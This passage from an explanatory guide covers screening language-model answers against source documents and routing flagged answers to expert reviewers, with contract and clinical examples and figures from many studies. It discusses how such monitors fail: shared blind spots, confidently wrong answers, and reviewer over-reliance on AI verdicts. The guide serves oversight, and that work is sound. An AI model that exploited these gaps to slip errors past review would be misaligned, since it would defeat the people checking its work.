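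Giving the checker the whole contract for every claim avoids that gap but can make the verdicts worse. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested this on 399 complex rumours from Twitter. They scored a fairly small model's verdicts with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false labels. The model scored 0.564 when the rumours were not split. When they were split and the parts were correctly labelled, it scored 0.627 if each part came with its own evidence and 0.587 if every part came with the full evidence. The smaller gain, from 0.564 to 0.587, could be due to chance.

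In real use, nobody supplies correct labels for the parts. When a model labelled them, the scores were 0.596 with evidence matched to each part and 0.434 with the full evidence repeated for each part. Splitting therefore seems worthwhile only if the screen can match each part to the right passage.

Labelling errors often involve inferences. For example, a strict checker may reject the date 30 September because it appears nowhere in the contract, although it follows from clause 12. Human reviewers make the same mistake. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* (Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), resident physicians rated GPT-4o's summaries of 31 calls about suspected heart attacks. They marked some reasonable inferences, such as that a pale or sweating patient was unstable, as hallucinations because nobody on the call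 had stated them.

Some of the more dangerous errors in those summaries looked better supported. Several times, a summary listed a drug as given when the referring doctor had only considered it or had it ready. The drug's name appears in the call, so a checker that relies on similar wording could easily accept the claim.

A text search can confirm that a quotation appears in the source, but the quotation may omit words that change its meaning. For example, a model might quote "The customer shall pay an exit fee of £2,000" from clause 13 of a contract, but stop just before "unless the supplier has raised its prices". A client whose supplier has raised its prices could then pay £2,000 they don't owe. The screen should therefore compare the claim with the whole sentence that contains the quotation.

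**Combining the labels** into one flag can cause many false alarms. The simplest rule flags any answer with at least one claim that the checker doesn't accept. Hobbs and Hinson measured two current commercial checkers, each of which accepted about 89% of supported claims. If such a checker's mistakes were independent, a fully supported answer with six claims would pass only 50% of the time (0.89⁶), and one with 20 claims only 10% of the time. Real mistakes probably cluster in certain answers, which would make false alarms somewhat less frequent, but the rule is still unusable for long answers.

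Averaging has the opposite flaw, because it can hide one false claim among many supported ones. *HalluScan* (2026) gives a formula that scores an answer as 1 minus the average probability that the evidence supports each claim, so a higher score is worse. An answer with 19 claims at a 0.95 probability of support and one false claim at 0.05 scores 0.095. A harmless answer with all 20 claims at 0.90 scores 0.10 and looks slightly worse. The rubric's total obscured the one serious error in the long contract memo in the same way.

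A better rule uses the lowest support score among claims someone would act on, such as dates, amounts and instructions, and also flags any contradiction. This rule would flag the claim about email but would not need to flag the remark about suppliers waiving fees.

### Unsupported, false and missing

That remark may well be true, since the contract simply doesn't deal with what suppliers usually do. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, distinguish two criteria that researchers often call by the same name, "hallucination":

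- An answer fails on *faithfulness* if it contains any claim that the reference does not back.
- An answer fails on *factual correctness* if any claim contradicts the reference, or if any specific claim, such as a name or date, is false.

Small models gave 900 answers to general-knowledge questions, each of which had a short reference answer. A human annotator judged 401 of the answers factually wrong. GPT-5.4 then judged all 900 twice, first with a prompt about faithfulness and then with one explaining that missing information is not the same as false information. With the second prompt, its false alarms fell from 381 to 76, but its misses rose from 4 to 47.

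Valjakka and colleagues emphasise how much closer the second prompt brought GPT-5.4 to the annotator. But it also raised the share of wrong answers that the model missed from 1% to 12%, which matters for a screen. The second prompt is still better for screening, because the first flagged three quarters of the correct answers. Claude Opus 4.7 changed much less, with false alarms falling from 84 to 54 and misses rising from 43 to 58, so a prompt that works with one checker needs testing again with another.

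Short reference answers make the gap between "unsupported" and "wrong" unusually wide. A contract summary should contain little that is not in the contract, so an unsupported claim there is more likely to be wrong. Hospital discharge summaries are at the other extreme. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (Dua, Wolff and colleagues, 2026), an automated check of 200 admissions found support in the earlier notes for 18.8% of the facts in physicians' summaries, compared with 65.4% and 63.5% for summaries by two language models. A screen for unsupported claims would have flagged the physicians far more often than the models. Many of the physicians' unsupported facts may have been decisions made at discharge, such as follow-up plans, that nobody had written down before.

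A screen also examines only what an answer contains, so it misses omissions such as the requirement for registered post or the exception to the exit fee. In the discharge study, the general-purpose model left out 4,210 of the 6,301 facts that the physicians had included and the notes supported. Not all of those mattered, but some omissions do. For *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), emergency physicians reviewed 100 summaries by GPT-4, by now an old model. Of the summaries, 42% contained information that was not in the original note and 47% omitted something relevant. One did not mention that staff had triggered the hospital's stroke protocol. On a harm scale from 0 to 7, omissions averaged 0.67 and invented content 0.42.

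Catching omissions requires a list of what the answer should contain. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, clinicians listed the key facts for each case and several language models voted on whether a summary included them. The models' verdicts agreed with the majority of seven physicians at a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. A contract service can use the must-have criteria from its rubric in the same way, for instance by checking whether every answer about termination explains how to deliver the notice.

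Screening answers against their source can't catch errors in the source itself. If the client uploaded the original contract but a later amendment requires six months' notice, the answer "30 September" is wrong even though the uploaded contract fully supports it. The service can still ask whether amendments exist and flag any answer that relies on a superseded guideline or statute.

### Comparing the methods

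| Method | What it compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | Claim and source | Often rejects claims that are true or follow by inference |
| Language-model checker | Claim and source | Depends on the prompt and misses many unsupported claims |
| Quote matching | Quotation and source | Can't tell whether a quotation supports the claim |
| Consistency check | Several answers to one question | Misses errors that the model repeats |

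**Entailment models** are small models trained to judge whether one text follows from another. They cost little to run and can run on an organisation's own computers, but they can be far too strict. The one that Valjakka and colleagues tested flagged 94% of the factually correct answers at its standard threshold. False alarms made up 98% to 99% of its errors.

A more basic doubt is whether these scores track human judgments of unsupported claims. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) used an entailment model to score 1,800 summaries of clinical trials and compared the scores with human ratings of 51 summaries. The scores had almost no correlation with the ratings for unsupported claims (r = −0.058, p = 0.686).

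This result is notable, but the evidence for it is limited. A single annotator, with no stated clinical expertise, made all the ratings. With 51 summaries, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.33 to 0.22, which rules out a strong relationship but not a weak one. The same entailment scores did correlate with the overall human rating, at 0.304.

Williams attributes the result to plausible claims getting normal entailment scores as long as they don't contradict the source. But a good entailment model should label such claims neutral and give them low scores. More likely causes are the small model and the averaging of its scores over all the sentences in a summary, which would hide one invented claim among many sound ones. Whatever the cause, an organisation shouldn't rely on entailment scores until it has compared them with its own experts' labels.

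**Language-model checkers** receive a claim and its evidence and return a verdict or a probability. The standard test is LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 29,320 human-labelled claims from 11 datasets. It uses balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims caught) ÷ 2

Guessing scores 50%. In November 2026, Hobbs and Hinson's own system scored highest, at 79.51%, but its lead over the best published rival, at 79.45%, could easily be due to chance. Progress has been slow, since MiniCheck-7B, a small checker from 2024, scored 77.4%, according to *HalluGuard* (2025).

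Accuracy varies widely around this average, depending on the type of text. The leading systems score around 90% on one dataset but only 59% to 61% on ExpertQA, which consists of specialists' questions from their own fields. ExpertQA is the closest match to the work of an expert panel, and the checkers do little better on it than guessing. Ambiguous labels may explain part of this, since all the leading systems get almost the same score. Finance can be just as hard. In *FISCAL* (2025), MiniCheck-7B labelled 58.6% of the claims in a financial test correctly, and retraining on financial examples raised this only to 62.6%.

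Two checkers with the same balanced accuracy can also make different mistakes. The two commercial checkers that accepted 89% of supported claims caught only about 67% of unsupported ones. Hobbs and Hinson's system combines them with a third, stricter model, and counts evidence against a claim only when two of the three agree. Compared with the strict model alone, the combined system accepted 2.7 percentage points more of the supported claims but caught 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones. Hobbs and Hinson defend this trade-off because false alarms waste experts' time and lead people to ignore the checker. A service may prefer the stricter model for catching serious errors.

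Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted citation errors in excerpts from American court briefs and asked AI agents with search tools to find them. An agent running GPT-5, a 2025 model, caught 84.4% of the errors with an F1 score of 55.0%, which together imply that only about 41% of its flags were correct. About a quarter of the citations in the test contained errors. Errors should be rarer in ordinary work, so a smaller share of its flags would be correct there.

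The agent caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented rulings, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) describes the same weakness in models, which accept a citation to the right case but the wrong page. Searching for the case name would not reveal the error, because the case exists. The checker needs the text of the cited page, which may be behind a subscription.

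**Consistency checks** need no source at all. The software asks the model the same question several times and measures how much the answers differ, on the theory that a model that is guessing will guess differently each time. One version, semantic entropy, groups answers with the same meaning and calculates:

entropy = −sum of p × ln(p)

where p is the share of answers in each group. If seven of ten answers give 30 September as the deadline and three give 31 October, the entropy is 0.61. If all ten agree, it is 0.

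Consistency checks can miss errors that a model repeats every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a "self-consistent error" as a wrong answer whose meaning stays the same across 15 further samples. A model that always overlooks clause 21 would produce such an error, and the entropy of its answers would be 0. In tests for *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone had an AUC of 0.595, where guessing scores 0.5. A combination of 31 signals reached 0.825, although that is the paper's own system on its own benchmark. Consistency checks make most sense for questions that come without a document, or as one signal among several.

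### Exact quotes that prove too little

Quote matching is the only one of the four methods that gives a certain result, because a passage either appears in the source or it doesn't. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well it works to require models to attach an exact quotation to every claim. They gave 14 models this instruction and 222 synthetic clinical questions, with relevant sections of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes.

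Their software accepted a quotation in three cases:

- It matched the source character for character.
- It matched after the software had removed differences in capitals, spacing, punctuation marks and formatting.
- It contained an ellipsis, and the fragments on either side appeared in the source in the same order.

The ellipsis rule is risky for a contract service. It would accept "The customer shall pay an exit fee … the supplier has raised its prices that year", which leaves out "unless" and reverses the condition. A service should either forbid ellipses or check the omitted words.

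Most models quoted accurately. Claude Opus 5 attached at least one exact quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test twice, Opus 5 reached about 43% both times, so 37.1% is somewhat low, but there is still a large gap between how often it quoted exactly and how often the quotations fully supported its claims.

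The most common fault was an added detail. In one answer, Opus 5 advised low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy, but its quotation supported only the drug and the dose, not the starting time. Less often, the claim overstated the strength of a guideline's recommendation, applied it to a wider group of patients or presented an association as a cause. The quotations fully supported only 28% of Opus 5's claims of 35 words or more, compared with 59% of those under 25 words.

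Most of the missing support was in text that the models had read. When Zhang and colleagues had another model search the same guideline sections for the missing evidence, the share of Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. The search found support for about nine in ten of the claims with an added detail, so the fault in most of these claims was the choice of quotation.

A screen that flagged every claim without a sufficient quotation would therefore flag 63% of Opus 5's claims, mostly because the model quoted poorly. The screen should first search the sections the model read for support, and flag a claim only if it finds none. Asking for a quotation that covers every point in the sentence also helped most models, but didn't close the gap. These findings come from medical questions that the guidelines could answer, which is a favourable setting.

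A language model judged whether the quotations supported the claims. On 70 cases, it agreed closely with two human annotators, both members of the research team (kappas of 0.86 and 0.81). Zhang and colleagues warn that a fully supported claim can still be clinically wrong or unsafe, for instance because the guideline is out of date.

### Setting the flagging threshold

Most screens give each answer a score, and someone has to choose the threshold for flagging it. The service can estimate the workload at each threshold without using expert time, by running the screen on a normal week's answers and counting how many it would flag. Sensitivity is harder to measure because it requires answers in which experts have already found serious errors.

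A random sample of 500 answers would contain only about ten errors. If the screen flagged eight of them, its true sensitivity could be from 49% to 94%. If it flagged 80 out of 100, the range would narrow to 71% to 87%, but the panel would need about ten weeks to find 100 errors by random review. The service can add errors found through complaints or audits. It should leave out errors that experts found only because the screen had flagged them, since including those would make the screen's sensitivity look much higher than it is.

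The procedure is then fairly simple:

1. Experts label the answers without seeing the screen's scores.
2. An analyst calculates, for each threshold, the share of known serious errors the screen would flag and the number of answers it would flag in a week.
3. The organisation chooses a threshold based on the harm from a missed error and the cost of a false alarm.
4. The analyst tests that threshold on labelled answers that played no part in choosing it.

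The last step guards against a threshold that happens to suit one set of answers. When Valjakka and colleagues tested a simple measure of word overlap on answers they had set aside, its kappa for one model fell from 0.40 to 0.35. The best threshold also varied by model, from 0.03 for one that wrote longer answers to 0.07 for another. A service should therefore repeat the procedure when it changes its model.

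The right threshold for accepting a claim depends on which errors matter more, so it is not always the one that agrees best with experts. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* describes a panel of five language models that checked facts in summaries of cancer research. Agreement with human experts peaked, at a kappa of 0.67, when four of the five had to accept a fact. Kappa gives equal weight to missed errors and false alarms. A service where missed errors matter more could require all five models to accept a fact, though this would cause more false alarms.

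In the running example, suppose the service chooses a threshold at which the screen flags 1,500 of the week's 10,000 answers and catches 160 of the 200 serious errors:

| | Serious error | No serious error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 1,340 | 1,500 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 8,460 | 8,500 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Three figures follow from the table:

sensitivity = 160 ÷ 200 = 80%

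error rate among flagged answers = 160 ÷ 1,500 = 10.7%

error rate among unflagged answers = 40 ÷ 8,500 = 0.47%

A flagged answer is about 23 times as likely to contain a serious error as an unflagged one, but roughly nine in ten flagged answers contain none. Many of those flags will still be correct, because the answer contains an unsupported claim that is harmless. The 40 missed errors would include omissions and faults in the source as well as claims that the checker wrongly accepted. The service would not know how many errors it had missed unless experts also reviewed a random sample of unflagged answers.

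These figures are optimistic. The hypothetical screen would have a balanced accuracy of 83%, a few points higher than the best checkers achieve on LLM-AggreFact. It would also have to find serious errors of every kind, which is harder than finding unsupported claims.

The next table compares this threshold with the stricter one from the earlier example and with a looser one. The figures for the looser threshold are also invented, but the pattern is typical, because lowering the threshold adds answers that look less suspicious than those already included.

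| Threshold | Answers flagged | Serious errors caught | Error rate, flagged | Error rate, unflagged | Extra answers flagged per extra error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 500 | 100 (50%) | 20% | 1.05% | 5 |
| Middle | 1,500 | 160 (80%) | 10.7% | 0.47% | 17 |
| Loose | 4,000 | 185 (92.5%) | 4.6% | 0.25% | 100 |

Moving from the strict threshold to the middle one adds 1,000 flags and catches 60 more errors. Moving from the middle to the loose one adds another 2,500 flags but catches only 25 more errors. The whole panel would need five weeks to read those 2,500 answers, and would find an error in one of every hundred. That could be worthwhile if each error might kill a patient, but probably not if it might cost a client a £2,000 fee.

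If experts notice four in five of the serious errors they read, reviewing every answer flagged at the middle threshold would stop 128 of the 200 errors, or 64%. The panel can't review every flagged answer, because 1,500 is three times its weekly budget. A slower, more thorough automated checker could screen the flagged answers first, but the service will still have to decide which ones experts should review.

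## Choosing which answers experts check

The panel can read only a third of the flagged answers, so the service needs a review queue to set the order in which answers go to experts. Types of answer that an expert must always read come first. The rest are ranked by how much harm a review is likely to prevent, and the service reserves some places for answers drawn at random.

### Answers that always need review

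A mandatory-review rule requires an expert to read every answer of a certain type, such as those that give a drug dose or a legal deadline, whatever their score. These rules suit cases where an error would cause great harm or where the model is known to do badly.

Errors often cluster in a few types of case. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini, a small 2025 model, the treatment histories of 136 people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. At each change of drugs, the model had to decide whether a new line of treatment had begun. Changes that involved a stem cell transplant made up 8.7% of the decisions but 34% of the errors. The model got 28% of these decisions wrong, compared with 5% of the others. Sending only the transplant decisions to a clinician would have caught a third of the errors, although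 this rule would need testing on new patients.

Rules for selecting answers should use the question as well as the answer, because a rule that searches answers for deadlines will miss an answer that leaves one out. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors checked 450 notes that GPT-4 had written from transcripts of primary care consultations. They found 286 omissions that could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment, but only 84 invented statements that could have done so. Asgari and colleagues emphasise that a larger share of the inventions were this serious (44%, compared with 17% of the omissions), but omissions were much more common overall.

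Answers that the screen can't process also need a rule, because a missing score is not the same as a low one. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), a project to correct two collections of sentences translated into formal logic, sends a person every output that its software can't parse. A contract service could do the same when a client uploads an unreadable scan.

Mandatory rules can use up the budget quickly. If 8% of the week's 10,000 answers mention a deadline, a rule covering all of them would require 800 reviews. The service then has to narrow the rule (for instance, to deadlines in the next 60 days), pay for more expert time, or stop giving deadlines without a lawyer. Before adopting a rule, the service should count how many of last week's answers the rule would have selected.

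### Writing a table of harm levels

Ranking the other answers requires agreement on how bad different errors would be. Asgari and colleagues use five harm levels: minor, significant, considerable, major and catastrophic. Inconvenience to one patient is minor, one death is major and several deaths are catastrophic. A safety case for the NHS's *111 Referral Standard* uses the same scheme and adds a five-step likelihood scale. Counting the people affected makes sense for language models, because a model can repeat one mistake in hundreds of answers.

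Examples make the levels easier to apply. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) describes a pilot at UC Davis Health, a Californian hospital system, where physicians rated errors in AI-written notes from 0 to 5. Reporting an electrocardiogram as an echocardiogram was a 2, and a wrong drug dose in the treatment plan was a 4. Each physician relied on personal judgment, and Taylor warns that ratings could vary between departments and institutions.

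A table for the contract service might look like this, with invented losses:

| Harm level | Consequence for the client | Example | Typical loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wasted time | The answer cites the wrong clause number | £50 |
| 2 | A loss the client can absorb | The answer omits the exception to the exit fee | £2,000 |
| 3 | A large loss | The answer says email notice is enough, and the contract renews for a year | £20,000 |
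| 4 | A threat to the business, or losses for many clients | The answer misreads a standard clause that hundreds of clients have signed | £500,000 |

The ranking formula multiplies by the harm values in the last column. If the service multiplied by the level numbers instead, one error that ruined a client would count the same as four that wasted ten minutes each. A medical panel may not want to express harm in money, but it can say how many errors at one level it would accept to avoid one at the next.

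Nobody knows what error an answer contains before reading it, so the ranking has to use the worst error that is reasonably likely for that type of question. For example, every question about ending a contract might start at level 3.

A senior professional who is accountable for harm to clients and can stop the service should approve the table. In a law firm, that could be the partner in charge of risk, and in a hospital, the medical director. UC Davis developed its rating form with its AI oversight committee. The people who build or sell the model can advise but shouldn't have the final say, because lower harm levels mean less review and faster answers.

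### Ranking the remaining answers

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose ranking answers by:

review value = probability of error × harm × correctability ÷ review cost

*Correctability* runs from 0 to 1. It is high when the evidence shows what is wrong and leaves little doubt about the right correction.

Suppose answer A states that a supplier is liable for "all losses", although the liability clause has exceptions that depend on facts the client hasn't given. Answer B gives a notice deadline that may not match clause 12.

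| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of error | 60% | 40% |
| Typical loss | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| Correctability | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Review time | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Value per minute, ignoring correctability | £1,200 | £800 |
| Value per minute, counting correctability | £240 | £720 |

Answer A is more likely to be wrong, so it would come first in a ranking by risk. If the ranking also counts correctability, answer B comes first, because a reviewer can settle the date by reading one clause.

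This can be misleading if the service holds answers back until an expert has read them. A reviewer who can't correct A can still withhold it and refer the client to a lawyer. If reviewing A would prevent 80% of the harm this way, the review is worth £960 a minute and A comes first again. A service should define correctability as the chance that a review prevents the harm by any means. Ease of correction matters most when the user already has the answer, or when leaving them without one would be dangerous.

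The formula also needs a probability of error, and a raw screening score isn't one. Oni and colleagues estimate it from how often clinicians have overturned the model's past decisions of the same kind:

probability of error = (decisions overturned + 4 × starting estimate) ÷ (decisions reviewed + 4)

The starting estimate comes from how clinicians have decided similar cases, and it counts as much as four reviews. For example, if the starting estimate for renewal clauses is 10% and lawyers have overturned 6 of 20 answers, the new estimate is (0.4 + 6) ÷ (4 + 20), or 27%.

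Oni and colleagues then simulated reviews, using decisions that clinicians had already made. They measured how many patients clinicians would have to review before only 5% of the whole group still had an uncorrected error. Ranking patients by past corrections required reviewing 44.6% of them, compared with 62.2% when ranking by the model's stated confidence and 81.9% when choosing at random. This is a substantial reduction in reviews, but the result comes from one disease and a small group.

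### What happened when correctability counted

Park and colleagues tested their formula on 720 constructed answers, two thirds about company reports and the rest about scientific claims. Half of the answers were correct, and the other 360 each contained one of five types of planted error. Review was limited to 20% of the answers, or 144. No human reviewers took part; fixed rules determined whether the available evidence was enough to correct a selected answer.

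| Ranking | Share of wrong answers left unreviewed | Share of wrong answers left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.800 | 0.911 |
| Risk only | 0.605 | 0.881 |
| Review value | 0.600 | 0.716 |
| Best possible | 0.600 | 0.600 |

With 144 reviews for 360 wrong answers, at least 216 of the wrong answers (60%) had to go unreviewed. Both rankings came so close to this minimum that the test can't show which finds errors better. But they selected different errors. Ranking by risk led to about 43 corrections, and ranking by review value led to about 102.

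The results by type of error, from one run, show where the extra corrections came from:

| Planted error | Assumed correctability | Reviewed | Correctable under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 1.00 | 56 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Reversed direction, such as a rise for a fall | 0.81 | 30 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 13 of 60 | 32 of 60 |
| Wrong conclusion | 0.20 | 45 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
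| Distorted scope | 0.09 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

Much of the gain follows from the design of the test. The ranking favours types of error that Park and colleagues assumed were easy to correct, and the test's rules count mostly those types as correctable. Park and colleagues acknowledge the connection and say the correctability values are assumptions that need checking against human reviews. When they raised all the values by 0.2, the advantage disappeared (the ranking left 0.888 uncorrected, against 0.881 for risk alone).

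Ranking by review value also left more harm unreviewed. When Park and colleagues weighted wrong answers by assumed harm, the ranking raised the share left unreviewed from 0.549 to 0.668. The ranking also helped less when errors were rarer. With 5% of answers wrong instead of half, it reduced the share left uncorrected from 0.632 to 0.551.

The most worrying result is that no answer with a distorted scope reached a reviewer. These answers apply a statement more widely than the evidence allows, for example by quoting the £2,000 exit fee without the "unless" clause that limits it. Real models make the same mistake. A service can choose between answers with similar harm levels by how correctable their errors are, but it should reserve some reviews for errors that are harmful and hard to correct.

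### How much targeting gains

The service in the running example could allocate its 500 reviews in several ways. The figures exclude mandatory reviews and assume that experts notice every serious error they read.

| How the service chooses 500 answers | Serious errors caught |
|---|---|
| At random from all 10,000 | About 10 |
| At random from the 1,500 flagged | About 53 |
| The 500 with the highest screening scores | About 100 |
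| 400 at random from the flagged, 100 at random from the unflagged | About 43 |

Checking a random sample of flagged answers finds about five times as many errors as checking the same number drawn from all answers, because 10.7% of flagged answers contain an error, compared with 2% overall. Checking the highest-scoring answers instead nearly doubles the number of errors found, provided the scores still predict errors as well as they did in testing.

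Gains on real errors are usually smaller. *EviSearch* (2026), a system that extracts data from clinical trial reports, sends an item to a person when its two AI agents disagree about it. The agents disagreed on 15.6% of items, which contained 40% of the errors. Reviewing these items raised accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%, while reviewing the same number at random would have raised it to 93.0%. Accuracy reached 98.0% only when people also checked the items that both agents had left empty, for a total of 63.4% of items reviewed. Many of the remaining errors were therefore items that both agents had wrongly left empty.

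### How targeting fails

**Shared blind spots** are the hardest failure to notice, because a score from the model itself can be wrong on the same questions as the model. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested three small open models on numerical questions about company filings. Between 5% and 19% of all answers were wrong even though the model gave the same answer in eight further attempts. When 20% of answers were selected for review, rankings based on the models' outputs caught only 7% to 25% of these confident errors. Random selection would have caught 20%, which is more than the ranking caught for one of the models.

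A model can remain confident in a wrong answer even when the retrieved evidence doesn't support it. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) examined 3,514 wrong answers for which the retrieved evidence was irrelevant or contradicted the answer. In 98.2% of them, the model still gave its answer a probability of at least 0.8.

Wang did better with a program that reads the model's internal activity, which caught 26% to 40% of the confident errors. The program only works on models that an organisation runs itself, and it became much less accurate when Wang applied it to another set of financial questions. Most services will do better if they combine the model's confidence with information from outside the model, such as a check against the source and the panel's past corrections.

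**False alarms** can take up much of reviewers' time. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) had experts check the 40 items on which a model was least confident, and they agreed with the model on 35. They also agreed with it on all 24 items drawn at random. These samples are too small to show that low confidence picked out errors, since the error rate in the items sampled at random could be as high as 14%.

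When banks screen payments for signs of crime, tuning the system to catch every past suspicious case leads to too many alerts and ineffective monitoring, warns the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks. An AI service that adds a review rule after every missed error will have the same problem. It should track how many errors each rule finds per hundred reviews, and narrow or drop rules that find almost none, unless the errors they are meant to catch would cause very great harm.

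**Some groups may never enter the sample.** In the UC Davis pilot, 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes with AI, and each was asked to assess 20. Most assessed fewer, so the results cover 356 notes, of which 5.3% had an error at one of the two highest harm levels. Four of the 356 notes came from obstetrics and gynaecology, and none came from the only endocrinologist. The lack of endocrinology notes is a serious gap because endocrinologists treat diabetes, and one of the errors at the highest harm level concerned the dose of a diabetes drug.

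Setting a minimum number of random reviews for each group closes this kind of gap, but slowly. If reviewers find no serious errors in 20 answers from one group, the group's true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 17%. For small groups, the service will have to combine several months of results or review more answers for a while.

**Risk tables go out of date** when the law, the users or the model changes. GPT-6.2 Sol left out key facts more often than its predecessor, so error probabilities learned from the older model would rank omissions too low. When the model changes, corrections to the old model's answers should count for less until the panel has reviewed enough answers from the new one. The harm table changes more slowly but still needs an owner and a review date. NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), the standard for health organisations that use IT systems,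 is still in force, and a consultation on revising it is open until 11 September 2026.

### Why some reviews must stay random

If the ranking behind a targeted queue gives a type of answer too low a probability of error, experts rarely read that type, so they record few corrections and the probability stays too low. Random reviews can correct this because they don't depend on anyone's idea of where the errors are.

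In the running example, moving 100 of the 500 weekly reviews from flagged to unflagged answers means catching about ten fewer errors a week. In return, experts read 1,000 unflagged answers in ten weeks and find about five serious errors. From this, the service can estimate that it misses roughly 14 to 99 errors a week among unflagged answers. The range is wide, but without the random reviews the service would have no estimate. The service can also use these reviews to spot large changes quickly. In a normal week, the 100 answers have only about a 38% chance of containing any serious error. If a new model raised the error rate among unflagged answers to 5%, the 100 answers would contain about five serious errors.

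A fifth of the review budget seems a reasonable starting point for the random share, with more after a change of model and less once results have been stable for several months. If the service reviews only the highest-ranked flagged answers instead of a random sample of all flagged answers, the random share must also cover the lower-ranked ones. Otherwise, those answers have no chance of review, and weighting the results later cannot correct for their absence.

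The best-documented practice comes from American litigation, where each side has to hand over relevant documents and software has long helped lawyers sort them. In *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues (several of whom work for Relativity, which sells such software) cite court decisions from 2018 onwards that describe the "elusion test", in which people check a sample of the documents that the software rejected. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* argues that people should also sample the documents that reviewers have already accepted or rejected.

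*Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a 2026 case, shows how this works with a language model. LinkedIn let Relativity's AI tool make the final decision on which documents were relevant, while people checked samples from each category (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, 2026). The judge refused the other side's request for the elusion estimate and the number of human reviewers because it had not shown a specific fault in the results (Arnold & Porter, *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny*, 2026). The case therefore documents a method, but not how well it worked. In another case in the same district, a court ordered a company to hand over a random sample of documents that its reviewers had marked as not relevant (Paul Hastings, *When the AI Is the Reviewer*).

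LinkedIn's samples of the AI tool's decisions also could not reveal anything that its searches had missed, because the company had first narrowed the documents with 25 search strings. Other services could easily make the same mistake. For reviews that combine several methods, Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a single sample from the whole collection. A contract service should likewise draw its random share from every answer it sends, including any that never went through the screen.

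## Helping reviewers with AI without making them defer to it

AI can help a review panel in two ways. An automated grader can judge every answer, and people then judge only those where its confidence is low. Or people can judge the answers with help from an AI assistant, which might find the relevant clauses, explain its reasoning or suggest a verdict. A service can also combine the two. Most of the experiments used crowd workers, and the studies of experts described here are all medical.

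### Splitting the work by confidence

Sending low-confidence cases to people raises accuracy only under two conditions. The AI's confidence must track its accuracy, and people must do better than the AI on the cases they receive. The second condition can easily fail, because cases that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too. The arithmetic is simple:

gain in accuracy = share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on those cases − the AI's accuracy on them)

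A model can have good *confidence calibration*, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and still fail the first condition. For example, a grader that reports 70% confidence in every verdict and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which verdicts to check.

Jain and colleagues tested this split on their 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies. Their AI fact-checker, built on the now old Gemini 1.5 Pro, searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. They took the most common verdict as its answer and the share of valid attempts that gave that verdict as its confidence.

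On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Using people's verdicts for those 280 and the AI's for the rest gave an accuracy of 89.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 80.6% for the majority verdict of several people. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the majority, still below the AI.) The formula gives the same gain of 1.6 points (280 ÷ 1,918 × 10.8 points).

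Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so 89.3% is probably a little too high. Other thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, which suggests the gain wasn't just due to a lucky choice of threshold.

The bigger problem is the errors that the AI made with confidence. These figures imply that it was wrong on about 236 sentences, but the 280 sentences that people judged included only about 111 of those, fewer than half. This is another reason to keep choosing some sentences for review at random.

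### What to show the reviewer

Jain and colleagues then compared ten groups of about 72 crowd workers each. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the AI fact-checker's output. The table shows results for three of the groups on the 280 low-confidence sentences.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
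| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is an estimate from the other figures.)

Showing reviewers the evidence alone was the only form of help that improved their accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right but caused *over-reliance*, which is accepting an AI's judgement where the reviewer alone would have done better. One likely reason is that the AI can misread good evidence and reach a wrong verdict, while a reviewer who sees only the evidence can still read it correctly.

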